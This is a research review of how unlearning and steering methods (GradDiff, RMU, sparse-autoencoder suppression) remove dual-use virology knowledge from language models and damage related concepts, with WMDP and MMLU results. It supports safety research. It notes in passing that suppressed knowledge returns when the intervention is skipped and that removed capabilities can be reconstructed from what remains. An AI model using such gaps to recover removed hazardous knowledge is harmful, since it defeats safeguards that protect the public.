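# How removing or steering narrow knowledge affects related concepts in AI models

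## What is removed, what surrounds it, and how damage is measured

Large language models learn from text on almost every subject, and some of what they learn could help someone build a weapon. Developers and researchers therefore look for ways to remove or suppress one body of knowledge in a trained model while keeping the rest usable. In biology, the standard case, a model should lose what it knows about engineering dangerous pathogens but still be able to help a medical student revise virology. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) ask whether training a model to forget one dangerous pathogen also makes it lose knowledge of flu, vaccines and basic immunology.

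Knowledge of this kind is *dual-use*, meaning that the same facts can be used for benefit or harm. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) questions some removal proponents' assumption that developers can single out dual-use topics such as synthetic biology or chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) conceded that removal may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggested giving the unrestricted model to approved users, such as virology researchers, and the altered model to everyone else. A medical student would probably get the altered model, so the quality of its virology still matters.

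### Targets and their neighbours

Suppose someone wants a model to forget birds. "Bird" is then the *target concept*, the narrow body of knowledge that the intervention should remove or suppress. The broader category, "animal", is the *parent concept*. Other kinds of animal, such as "fish" and "mammal", are *sibling concepts*, and a kind of bird, such as "sparrow", is a *child concept*.

Whether a loss counts as damage depends on where it occurs. A model that has forgotten birds should also have forgotten sparrows, so loss in the child is intended. Loss on fish is *collateral damage*, which means loss of knowledge or ability outside the target. Loss in the parent is harder to judge because knowledge about animals includes knowledge about birds. A test on animals that includes some bird questions should show a small drop even after a perfect removal, and only the drop beyond that counts as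 damage. *Specificity* is the degree to which an intervention affects the target and nothing else.

The scientific tree that matters most in this literature runs from biology to virology to dual-use virology. "Dual-use Virology" is a category in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues built. One version of the test has 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Of its 1,520 biology questions, 240 are in the dual-use virology category. When dual-use virology is the target, virology is the parent, biology is one level above virology, and diagnosis and vaccination are siblings. The medical student's questions are almost all about the parent and the siblings.

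Researchers partly choose where the target knowledge ends. Li and colleagues did not want to publish sensitive information, so they wrote the WMDP questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous material. Their scale of hazard runs from general biology through expert-level virology to bioweapons. They aim to remove knowledge from the middle of the scale so that bioweapons knowledge becomes unreachable, while keeping as much general biology as possible. A model that does badly on WMDP after the removal has therefore lost, by design, some knowledge that is only related to the hazardous material.

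The knowledge to be removed must be specified through texts, because a training algorithm cannot take a concept as input. The *forget set* contains texts on what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains texts on what it should keep. For biology, Li and colleagues drew the forget set from research papers and used Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also gathered retain texts on ordinary biology, but found that their method worked better when the two sets differed clearly in content, because similar retain texts could reteach the model what it had just lost. This choice leaves the subjects closest to the target without retain texts to protect them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) sorts Wikipedia into three parts: biology to forget, adjacent subjects (medicine,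 chemistry, earth and environment), and everything else to retain. The models learned from all three parts, but the unlearning runs used only the first and last, so that the adjacent articles could be used to test for damage.

### How the interventions work

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its computation. As text passes through the model's successive layers, each layer produces a long vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are the *activations*, and the vector that encodes a text or concept at a given layer is its *representation*. *Unlearning* changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge. *Steering* changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

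The simplest form of unlearning reverses ordinary training. Training lowers the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Gradient ascent* takes the forget set and moves the weights, step by step, in the direction that raises this quantity. Because the same weights also serve other knowledge, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, note that the procedure often hurts knowledge outside the forget set. The usual remedy is a second term for the retain set. The combination goes by the name of gradient difference, or GradDiff, and it minimises

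L(θ) = CE(θ; retain) − λ · CE(θ; forget)

where θ stands for the weights, CE for the mean cross-entropy on a set of texts, and λ for a positive number that sets how much forgetting counts against retention. Each step takes a batch from both sets and follows the combined slope.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the second term can always fall further, and a run left unchecked will eventually wreck the model's general language ability. Wybitul and colleagues stopped their runs once the loss on biology text slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology. They regarded any further rise as degradation of the model rather than removal of biology. They also used a weighted variant that multiplies each token's loss by a power of the probability the model gives that token, so that training first raises the loss on the tokens the model predicts most confidently.

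*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations inside the network instead of on the final predictions. Li and colleagues introduced it, and in one version of their paper it has the name CUT, for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self at one chosen layer. In the form that Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, set out, the loss has these parts:

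L(forget) = average over forget texts of Σ ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

L(retain) = average over retain texts of Σ ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

L = L(forget) + α · L(retain)

The sums run over the tokens t of a text. The vector h_new(t) is the activation in the model being trained, h_old(t) is the activation in the frozen copy, u is a random unit vector, and c sets how far along u the activations on forget texts should move. The first line pushes those activations to an arbitrary place where later layers can make little use of them. The second line keeps activations on retain texts close to their original values, and α sets how strongly it does so. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it.

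The CUT version has the same retain term but a less arbitrary target. Li and colleagues gave the frozen model two prompts for a keyword such as "bioterrorism", one telling it that it is a novice on the subject and the other that it is an expert. They subtracted the expert activation from the novice activation to get a vector v, then trained the model so that h_new on forget texts approached h_old + c·v. They intended this to leave the model with a novice's knowledge of the hazardous subject.

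A short piece of algebra shows why RMU might harm neighbours. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the forget loss over m activations z₁, …, zₘ with mean z̄ (up to a constant factor) into

(1/m) Σ ‖zⱼ − c·u‖² = ‖z̄ − c·u‖² + (1/m) Σ ‖zⱼ − z̄‖²

The first term on the right moves the centre of the forget activations to the target point, and the second pulls those activations closer together. If training drives both terms to zero, later layers receive the same vector for every forget text, which erases all distinctions among those texts. The same could happen to an ordinary virology text whose activations resemble those of the forget set, unless something in the retain set keeps its activations from moving.

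Steering needs no training of the model. At one layer the operator adds a scaled vector to the activations,

h ← h + β·v

and the remaining layers process the altered state. The vector v is a direction that stands for a concept or behaviour, and β sets the strength; a negative β pushes away from the concept. To obtain v, researchers usually subtract average activations in one group of examples from those in another. In the recipe of *Steering Awareness* (2025), one side of the subtraction is a prompt asking the model to talk about the concept and the other is the mean over 152 neutral words. Some groups keep the length that the subtraction happens to produce. Others, as in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), rescale v to length one and adjust the dose to the typical size of activations at that layer, so that β means roughly the same thing across layers. Equal doses need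 not have equal effects even so: as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the effect of a fixed vector depends on the state to which it is added and on the computation that follows. The side effects of steering are the changes it causes in behaviours other than the one it aims at.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) allows a more selective form of the same idea. It is a second network that splits a model's activations into many *features*, few of them active at once. In symbols, it approximates an activation as

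h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the token at hand, zero for most features most of the time. Many features respond to a recognisable theme, for example text about mutation and natural selection. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used such features to suppress hazardous biology. They measured how often each feature was active on the forget texts and on general Wikipedia text, discarded those active on more than a small share of the general text (1%, for instance), and kept the ones most frequent on the forget texts. Whenever a chosen feature became active, they replaced its strength fᵢ with a fixed negative value −k. That shifts the activation by −(fᵢ + k)·dᵢ, which is steering with a switch: the push happens only on tokens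 where the feature fires. An everyday virology question that triggers the same feature will get the same push. The weights do not change, so the knowledge remains in the model, and anyone who can run the model without the intervention has it back.

### Measuring what went missing

Most studies count correct answers on multiple-choice tests. They usually use WMDP to measure knowledge of the target and MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, to measure what the model has kept. MMLU has separate sections on virology and college biology, so researchers can score both the parent (virology) and the level above it (biology). The overall average is much less sensitive to damage in a single subject. If accuracy in one subject fell by 30 points and the other 56 stayed the same, an average that weights subjects equally would fall by about half a point.

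Guessing among four options gives 25%, so 25% and not zero is the mark of complete forgetting. The floor also compresses the scale, and Atil and colleagues correct for it with

(accuracy − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25)

with negative values set to zero. An accuracy of 40% becomes 0.2, a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A low score has its own ambiguity, since a model that always picks the same letter also gets about a quarter of the answers right. Farrell and colleagues dealt with luck by asking each question in all 24 possible orders of its four options. They tested unlearning only on questions that the original model answered correctly every time, and expected a model without the knowledge to be right in no more than 6 orders of the 24.

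Rinberg and colleagues measure damage to each concept by subtracting accuracy after the intervention from accuracy before it. The test questions must be new to the model. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), who study models that handle both images and text, object in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that many benchmarks score forgetting and retention on the same examples used in the unlearning run. On those examples, a model can appear to have forgotten the target knowledge and retained the rest, even when its wider knowledge has changed quite differently.

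*Perplexity* needs no questions at all. It is the exponential of the mean cross-entropy on a text, and it rises as the model predicts the text less well. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, divide perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before it. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means that the model has become, on average, as uncertain as if it had twice as many equally likely next tokens to choose from. They compute the ratio on the forget set, on other texts from the same subject and on texts from distant subjects. To compare damage with the forgetting achieved, they use

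ρ = log(ratio on the neighbouring text) / log(ratio on the forget text)

If perplexity quadruples on the forget set and doubles on a neighbouring subject, ρ is 0.5. A value near 0 indicates selective removal, near 1 equal harm to both, and above 1 more harm to the neighbour than to the target. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is sensitive, but it is affected by changes in wording and style as well as in knowledge, so Su and colleagues checked it against multiple-choice questions drawn from the same passages.

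A damage score means little without a measure of forgetting, because an intervention that hardly affects the target will spare its neighbours too. The *retain–forget trade-off* is how much retained knowledge is lost for a given amount of forgetting. To draw it as a curve, researchers run one method many times with different settings (the λ, α and c of the formulas above, or the learning rate) and plot each run's retention against its forgetting. The runs that no other run beats on both axes form the frontier. A published model is one point on that frontier, and Shkabrii and colleagues warn that the rule for picking the point can change which method looks best.

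Researchers summarize such a curve in several ways. Wybitul and colleagues compare the rise in loss on retain texts at one fixed rise in loss on forget texts. Chew and colleagues similarly define *retention cost* as how much the score on other concepts has dropped by the time the score on the target falls to a preset level. Shkabrii and colleagues take the area under the frontier, which equals 1 when a method reaches full forgetting with no damage elsewhere. When the models start with different amounts of knowledge, as in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), researchers first divide every score by its value before unlearning. The area is convenient for ranking methods, but the damage at a particular level of removal is more useful to a developer who needs that level, since a method with a good area can still do badly when removal is strong.

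### Why neighbours suffer, and how removal falls short

Removing dual-use virology from a model can lower its performance on virology in general in two ways, which Rinberg and colleagues call unavoidable and incidental. The drop is unavoidable when the subjects depend on one another. For example, a model without knowledge of birds cannot identify which living animals descend from dinosaurs, although the question belongs to the study of animals in general. The removed knowledge can also depend on harmless knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) stresses that models can reconstruct a removed capability from the harmless knowledge that remains. Preventing this would require removing some of that harmless knowledge too.

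Incidental loss happens when an imprecise method removes more than it needs to. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of two researchers whose names often appear together in the training texts. A gradient-based method meant to remove one may suppress both, even though their work is unrelated.

*Entanglement*, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure inside a model, falls between these cases. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, traces it to shared vocabulary, to early and middle layers that process benign and hazardous texts similarly, and to networks representing more features than they have dimensions. None of this follows from virology itself. A model trained differently might store the same facts further apart, which Wybitul and colleagues set out to test. But a developer who already has a trained model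 must work with the entanglement it has.

Chew and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that removing knowledge a model learned in its main training run causes some loss of what it should retain. The leading term of their lower bound on this loss grows with the square of the forgetting required. If the model instead learned the target in a late round of extra training, a developer can restore the earlier weights and lose nothing else. The proof does not estimate how much would be lost by removing virology from any particular model. Comparing methods is a more practical way to find out how much damage is avoidable. If two methods remove the target from the same model equally well and one does half the damage, at least half of the other's damage was avoidable. The smallest loss that any method achieves is an upper limit on the unavoidable part.

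Peleg and colleagues call damage outside the target *over-forgetting*, and Ronchetti calls it *concept bleeding*. The opposite failure is *under-forgetting*, in which the model still produces the target knowledge when a question takes another form. Under-forgetting is hard to test because, although the target is a finite list of facts, people can ask for each one in endless ways. Testing fully for over-forgetting would mean checking everything else the model knows, which nobody can list. To test for under-forgetting, Peleg and colleagues ask for a fact directly, then in reverse, with the answer supplied and the topic missing, and then indirectly, through clues that the model must combine. An indirect question about the Challenger disaster gives the month and year of the accident but doesn't name the shuttle.

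*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) distinguishes suppressing direct recall from *deep unlearning*, a stricter standard under which a model must also be unable to infer the target fact from what it retains. This standard closes a real loophole, but it also requires removing any other facts that would let the model work out the answer. For dual-use virology, some of those facts are in medical students' textbooks.

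## Theory: how broad and narrow concepts are arranged inside a model

How much a model loses beyond the unavoidable minimum may depend on how it represents nested concepts. If the vector for "bird" contains the vector for "animal" as a component, removing everything along the bird vector will also remove part of the animal vector, and therefore part of the vector for "fish", which contains it too. Researchers have derived this kind of geometry for ordinary nouns and found it, approximately, in several models. It could help predict which related concepts an intervention will damage most, but applying it to virology is a large extrapolation from ordinary nouns.

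### A child concept as its parent plus a refinement

The most precise account comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as two parts. The first turns the text so far into a vector h, the output of the last layer. The second holds one fixed vector g(y), called the *unembedding*, for every token y in the vocabulary. The dot products between them set the probability of each possible next token:

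P(y) = exp(h·g(y)) / Σ exp(h·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. If someone adds a vector v to h, the log-odds between two tokens y₁ and y₀ change by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), whatever the text was.

Before measuring any angles, Park and colleagues *whiten* the unembeddings by subtracting the mean and rescaling the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction. With a matching change to h, the model's predictions stay exactly the same, but the angles between vectors change.

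In their definitions, a concept corresponds to a set of tokens, and one concept falls under another if its set lies inside the other's. The set for "animal", for example, includes "dog" and "owl". A vector v_w represents the concept w if adding any positive multiple of it to h makes words in the set for w more likely but does not change the probabilities of concepts that can vary independently of w, such as the output language, or the relative probabilities of the concepts that fall under w. Adding the animal vector should therefore make an animal word more likely without favouring dogs over owls.

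The geometry follows from that last requirement. If the animal vector must not favour "dog" over "owl", it must have the same dot product with both unembeddings, and by the same reasoning with the unembedding of every animal word. With a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with every other word is zero. Park and colleagues use the shared value to fix the length of the vector, and then prove that for any child z of a parent w

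v_w · (v_z − v_w) = 0

Adding v_bird − v_animal moves probability from other animals to birds. By definition, adding v_animal leaves the odds of birds against other animals unchanged, so v_animal must be at right angles to that difference.

A child is thus its parent plus a *refinement* at right angles to the parent:

v_bird = v_animal + r_bird

|v_bird|² = |v_animal|² + |r_bird|²

The bird vector contains the whole animal vector and is longer. The same pattern repeats further down the tree, so the step from "organism" to "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "bird".

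Siblings share the parent vector and differ in their refinements. Park and colleagues prove that k siblings form a *simplex* (a triangle for three siblings, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can set the siblings' probabilities freely. If birds, fish and mammals lay on a single line, no step along that line could make fish more likely while keeping the ratio of birds to mammals constant. All of these results describe what concept vectors must look like if they exist, but whether they exist in a real model has to be measured.

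### The WordNet test and the dispute over it

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific meanings. They kept each concept with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They estimated a vector for each concept from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. If the theory is right, the dot product of a word's unembedding with the concept vector, divided by the vector's squared length, should be 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the held-out members dropped to about 0.

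They also added concept vectors to h. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" changed the log-odds between plant words and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal words and reptile words by −0.06. The average for the child concepts is close to the zero the theory requires, but the standard deviation across pairs of words is 1.2, so many individual pairs must have moved noticeably.

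The cosines between parents and refinements were also close to zero, and this result drew an objection. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that such right angles and simplices turn up "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". There are two ways in which this could happen. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles anyway. Nested word lists can also produce the result by averaging alone. Suppose that a parent vector is the average of N unrelated word vectors, each with squared length m and all at right angles to one another, and that the child vector is the average of n of them. Then

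v_parent · v_parent = m/N and v_child · v_parent = m/N

so the refinement is at right angles to the parent whatever the words mean. A child list of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" would pass the test under any parent list that included those words.

Park replied to critics by pointing to controls added in a later version of the paper. Replacing the true parent with a random concept moved the cosines well away from zero, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain the near-zero cosines for true parents. The researchers also estimated each concept from an independent 70% of its words, so that the child's word list no longer lay inside the parent's. The real vectors were then still at right angles, but the shuffled ones were not. For WordNet nouns, these controls answer both objections.

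The right angles depend on the whitening. When Park and colleagues subtracted the mean but did not rescale, the cosines were no longer near zero. Their method for estimating the correct transformation works only for the last layer, and they call the geometry of the internal layers an open question. Most steering vectors, and unlearning methods such as RMU, act on internal layers in the model's original, unwhitened coordinates.

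### An explanation from word statistics

Park and colleagues derive the right angles from what a concept vector ought to do. The texts alone may be enough to produce nearly the same arrangement, according to Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They begin with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on which words occur near it. They assume that the association between two words (how much more often they occur together than chance would predict) depends only on d, the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree. In their data the average association falls roughly as

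f(d) = α·exp(−β·d)

With their fitted value of β, 1.235, each extra step cuts the association to about 29% of what it was.

From this, Nava and Wyart prove that the main axes of variation among the word vectors follow the tree from the top down. In a small tree of organisms, every word has the same sign on the first axis. The second axis separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Finer distinctions come later and account for less of the variation. They checked the prediction on small trees sampled from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word. The axes of word2vec vectors and of Gemma 2B's unembeddings both matched the predicted axes much better than a control with shuffled labels did.

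In a repeat of Park and colleagues' test, the refinements were nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to their parent concepts, even in the noise-free version of the theory. The near-right angles could therefore simply reflect which words people use together, so they are weak evidence that training builds any special mechanism for hierarchy.

On this account, the training texts would matter more than the official classification of subjects to someone who wants to remove dual-use virology. Ordinary and dual-use virology share much of their vocabulary, so a model would represent them similarly however they are classified. This fits Ronchetti's view that shared vocabulary is one cause of entanglement. However, the proof covers word2vec, not the training of modern language models. Nava and Wyart also left out ambiguous words, whereas a language model has to handle words like "culture" and "host",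 which can mean different things in a virology paper and a newspaper.

### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked at the layers that Park and colleagues had left out. They used trees of locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only the memberships that a model already answered correctly. For each level of each tree they fitted a linear map

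parent ≈ W·child + b

which takes, for example, the activation for "Osaka" to the activation for "Japan". From the map they derived one direction for each parent. They then tested these directions on branches that they had not used for fitting. In the tree of locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

They report two scores. *Accuracy* is the share of children whose activation has its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction. *Causality* measures whether the directions can change the model's answer. For the prompt "Paris is part of", the researchers subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany, and count a success if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France". Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had these scores:

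| Tree | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The tree of research topics most resembles the path from biology to virology, and it scored lowest on both measures. On the smaller set of examples that all four tested models answered correctly, causality for research topics was only 0.12 to 0.19. The parent field of a research topic can often be read from the activations, but pushing along the same directions seldom changes the model's answer.

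The information about hierarchy was fairly compact. Scores peaked with maps restricted to about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. A map fitted on one tree often gave reasonable accuracy on another, but its causality fell sharply, for some pairs of trees almost to zero. This is mildly encouraging for specificity, because an intervention on the tree of organisms might leave the tree of locations alone. It is less encouraging for concepts within the same tree, such as the target's parent and siblings. Causality also measures only whether the intended answer changed, not whether other answers did.

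Category membership is a small part of what a model knows about a subject. A medical student needs to know how a virus enters a cell, how the immune system responds and what a test result means. We cannot tell from the geometry of nouns where a model stores such facts, or whether it nests them the same way. Dual-use virology also fits poorly with Park and colleagues' definition of a concept as a set of words, because most of the words in a dual-use question also occur in ordinary virology textbooks, and the hazard comes from how the facts combine. Training experiments that leave a subject out, or keep it apart from related subjects, test more directly whether bodies of fact are entangled.

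### What the measured angles would imply

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured the angles in 44 models, of which 25 process images and 19 process language. They represented each concept by the average vector of its members, took the parent and sibling relations from WordNet, and whitened each model's vectors. They then repeated the measurement with a random unrelated concept in place of the parent:

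| Cosine between | With the true parent | With a random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Refinement and parent | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Refinements of two siblings | −0.30 | 0.73 |

The negative value in the last row means that the vectors from a parent concept to its children point away from each other, like the vectors from the centre of a simplex to its corners. In a regular tetrahedron, the cosine between two such vectors is −0.33. The pattern held at every layer, which extends the evidence beyond the last layer, but again only after whitening.

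The value of 0.00 for refinements and parents is an average over a symmetric spread, so many individual pairs are not at right angles. Part of this result may also come from how the class averages are computed. If a parent class's average includes the members of its child class, the nested-list effect would appear here too, and swapping in a random parent would not reveal it.

Shang and colleagues also compared different language models, using a rotation to line up their spaces. The step from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", then pointed in much the same direction across models, with an average cosine of 0.91, so the arrangement is not specific to one model. Shared word statistics or the large overlap in the models' training texts could explain this similarity.

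The cosines can illustrate why deleting a narrow concept might hurt broad ones. What follows is arithmetic that explains the geometry; it is neither a finding nor a procedure. Suppose that the cosines held exactly and that all siblings had length 1. Let p be the parent, c = p + r the child and s = p + q a sibling, where r and q are the refinements. Because r is at right angles to p, the cosine between child and parent equals the parent's length, so

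|p|² = 0.72² ≈ 0.518

|r|² = |q|² = 1 − 0.518 = 0.482

c·s = |p|² + r·q = 0.518 − 0.30 × 0.482 ≈ 0.37

Deleting the direction of c from a vector removes a share of its squared length equal to the square of its cosine with c. The child would lose everything, the parent 0.72², or about 52%, and the sibling 0.37², or about 14%. A concept at right angles to the child would lose nothing. The parent loses more than the sibling because the child vector contains the whole parent vector, while the sibling is linked to the child only through the parent component, and the two refinements partly cancel that link.

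Even the arithmetic behind the sibling's figure is approximate. If the vector for the random concept in the control were the same length as the siblings' vectors and at right angles to both, the 0.73 in the last row would imply a cosine of about 0.46 between siblings, and a loss of 21%. These figures are averages over many families of concepts, so they need not be exactly consistent with each other.

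The share of squared length that a parent vector loses also doesn't measure how much knowledge the model loses. A vector that loses 52% of its squared length keeps 69% of its length, and the model's exam accuracy could fall sharply or not at all.

Unlearning also differs from deleting a direction. Deletion applies the same linear operation to every activation, while the effect of a weight change on a new text depends on all the computation those weights take part in. RMU's random target has no particular relation to the concept's direction, and GradDiff has no target direction. Two unlearning runs that start from the same model, and so from the same concept geometry, can damage sibling concepts to different degrees because they used different retain sets. Steering does work along a direction, although usually at an earlier layer and without whitening. Forecasting studies have to test whether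 the angles predict the damage from real interventions.

### How sparse autoencoders handle nested concepts

Park and colleagues doubted that giving each concept its own feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would avoid the problem for nested concepts, because the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap so much. They suggested that one feature for "animal" and separate features for what distinguishes mammals and birds would be easier to tell apart. But SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, and this division does not always score best on that objective.

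One common result is *feature splitting*, in which a single feature of a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. A feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lowercase l. Splitting is manageable because someone who wants to suppress the parent concept can look for all the narrower features.

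*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied it with first letters, where the correct answer for every token is known. In one SAE, a feature seemed to mark words that begin with S, but it stayed inactive on the word "short", which had a feature of its own. The explanation lies in the training objective. Suppose that the activation for "short" is the sum of a direction for the initial S and a direction for the word itself:

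h = d_S + d_short

The SAE can reconstruct h with two active features, one for d_S and one for d_short, or with a single feature whose direction is d_S + d_short. Both reconstruct h equally well, but the second option uses one fewer active feature, so training favours it. As a result, the general feature activates on words that begin with S, except for "short".

A small simulation supports this explanation. Chanin and colleagues created four features with random, mutually perpendicular directions and trained an SAE on sums of them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature occur only when another was present, as a child concept occurs only where its parent does. The SAE absorbed the parent into the child but still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly. Absorption can therefore happen even when feature directions are perpendicular.

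In the real model, the direction of the "short" feature had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for an initial S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed about as much to the S direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. With the S component removed from its direction, switching it off had little effect.

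Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only clear-cut cases, so they think it probably underestimates the problem. More recently, Jin, Wang and colleagues described absorption as widespread in large SAEs in their paper *C²R*. They attribute it to training that treats each sample separately, which lets the SAE assign the same concept to different features in different samples. To counter this, they add a training term that rewards consistency.

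Absorption matters for methods like that of Farrell and colleagues, which push only on tokens where a chosen feature is active. A feature labelled "viruses" might be inactive on a well-known virus that has its own feature, so the intervention would miss that virus. Suppressing the specific virus's feature could instead affect too much. Its direction may include the absorbed component for viruses in general, so the push would also move the activation away from the parent concept. Both risks are inferences from a spelling task, and nobody in this line of work has measured absorption for biology and virology. A feature's label doesn't show which specific cases the feature misses, because researchers usually choose labels by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

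*Matryoshka SAEs*, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, change the training objective to discourage absorption. Their name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The features have a fixed order, and training asks several nested groups, such as the first thousand features, the first four thousand and the full set, to reconstruct the activation on their own. If M is the set of group sizes, the reconstruction loss is

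L = Σ (over m in M) ‖h − b − Σ (i ≤ m) fᵢ·dᵢ‖²

A small group has room only for broad concepts, so a feature for the initial S would tend to appear in an early group and one for "short" in a later one. If the S feature were inactive on "short", the small group would reconstruct that word badly, because it has no other feature to compensate. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active on its children, but only when the parent belongs to a smaller group than the child. If both first appear in the same group, the SAE can still use one fewer active feature by merging them.

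## Exam tests by subject: biology and virology after hazardous knowledge is unlearned

If virology relates to its dual-use branch as "animal" relates to "bird", the geometry suggests that removing the dual-use branch should harm virology more than other branches of biology. Exam scores test this less precisely than angles but more directly, because models can take the same exam before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues made this comparison in the study that introduced WMDP. Scores in college biology fell slightly, while scores in introductory virology fell to the level of guessing in most of the models they tested.

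### Questions written around the hazard

The WMDP questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, but not the hazardous knowledge itself. The category on enhanced pandemic pathogens, for example, covers precursors in the form of published research that comes before the development of new viruses. Questions on a chemistry topic such as procurement vary widely in hazard, and WMDP uses neighbouring questions, close to the boundary of what is sensitive, to approximate the sensitive ones. Some components of a cyberweapon also have legitimate uses, so WMDP tests components that are mainly offensive. It mostly avoids defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because removing it would make a model less useful to people with good intentions.

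Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a total cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. In biology and chemistry, two further experts judged whether a question was too sensitive to release. The team withheld 122 biology questions and used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, two open models from 2023, scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The public questions therefore seem to be a good proxy, at least in multiple-choice form.

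The biology forget set contains the papers from which the question writers drew their questions, but a model could have learned the answers elsewhere. *SHRED* (2026) compares the correct answers with the forget texts and finds that 92.9% of biology answers and 46.1% of cybersecurity answers share at least one long keyword with them. Many of those matches are coincidental, and a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget texts. A method that made a model forget only those texts would therefore lower its WMDP score only partway to 25%. To reach 25%, the method must also affect related knowledge, and the WMDP score alone does not show whether that effect spread too far or not far enough.

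Li and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology and hazardous cybersecurity in the same model. To see how far the effect spread, they tested the model on four related MMLU subjects: college biology and virology, which are close to hazardous biology, and college computer science and computer security, which are close to hazardous cybersecurity.

### Scores before and after

The study exists in two versions with different questions, methods and scores. The first release had 4,157 questions and used CUT, the method that pushes activations from "expert" towards "novice". After further tests, Li and colleagues concluded that CUT worked by making activations larger and that the novice direction was unnecessary, so they replaced it with a random direction in RMU. The 2024 conference version has 3,668 questions, including 1,273 on biology, of which 228 are on dual-use virology. Even the unaltered Zephyr-7B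 has different college biology scores in the two versions (65.3% and 68.1%), so scores from before unlearning in one version cannot be compared with scores from after unlearning in the other.

These are the scores with CUT, in per cent. The margin is the difference between the original score and the 25% expected from guessing.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Margin lost | Yi-34B | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
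| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 2% | 88.2 → 81.9 | 10% |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | all | 56.6 → 27.7 | 91% |
| Computer security | 63 → 50 | 34% | 84 → 46 | 64% |
| All 57 subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 4% | 72.9 → 69.0 | 8% |

Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 27.4 points above guessing in virology, and afterward it scored 2.1 points below. In college biology it started 40.3 points above guessing and lost 0.7 points, about 2% of that margin. MMLU's college biology section has 144 questions, so 0.7 points is one question.

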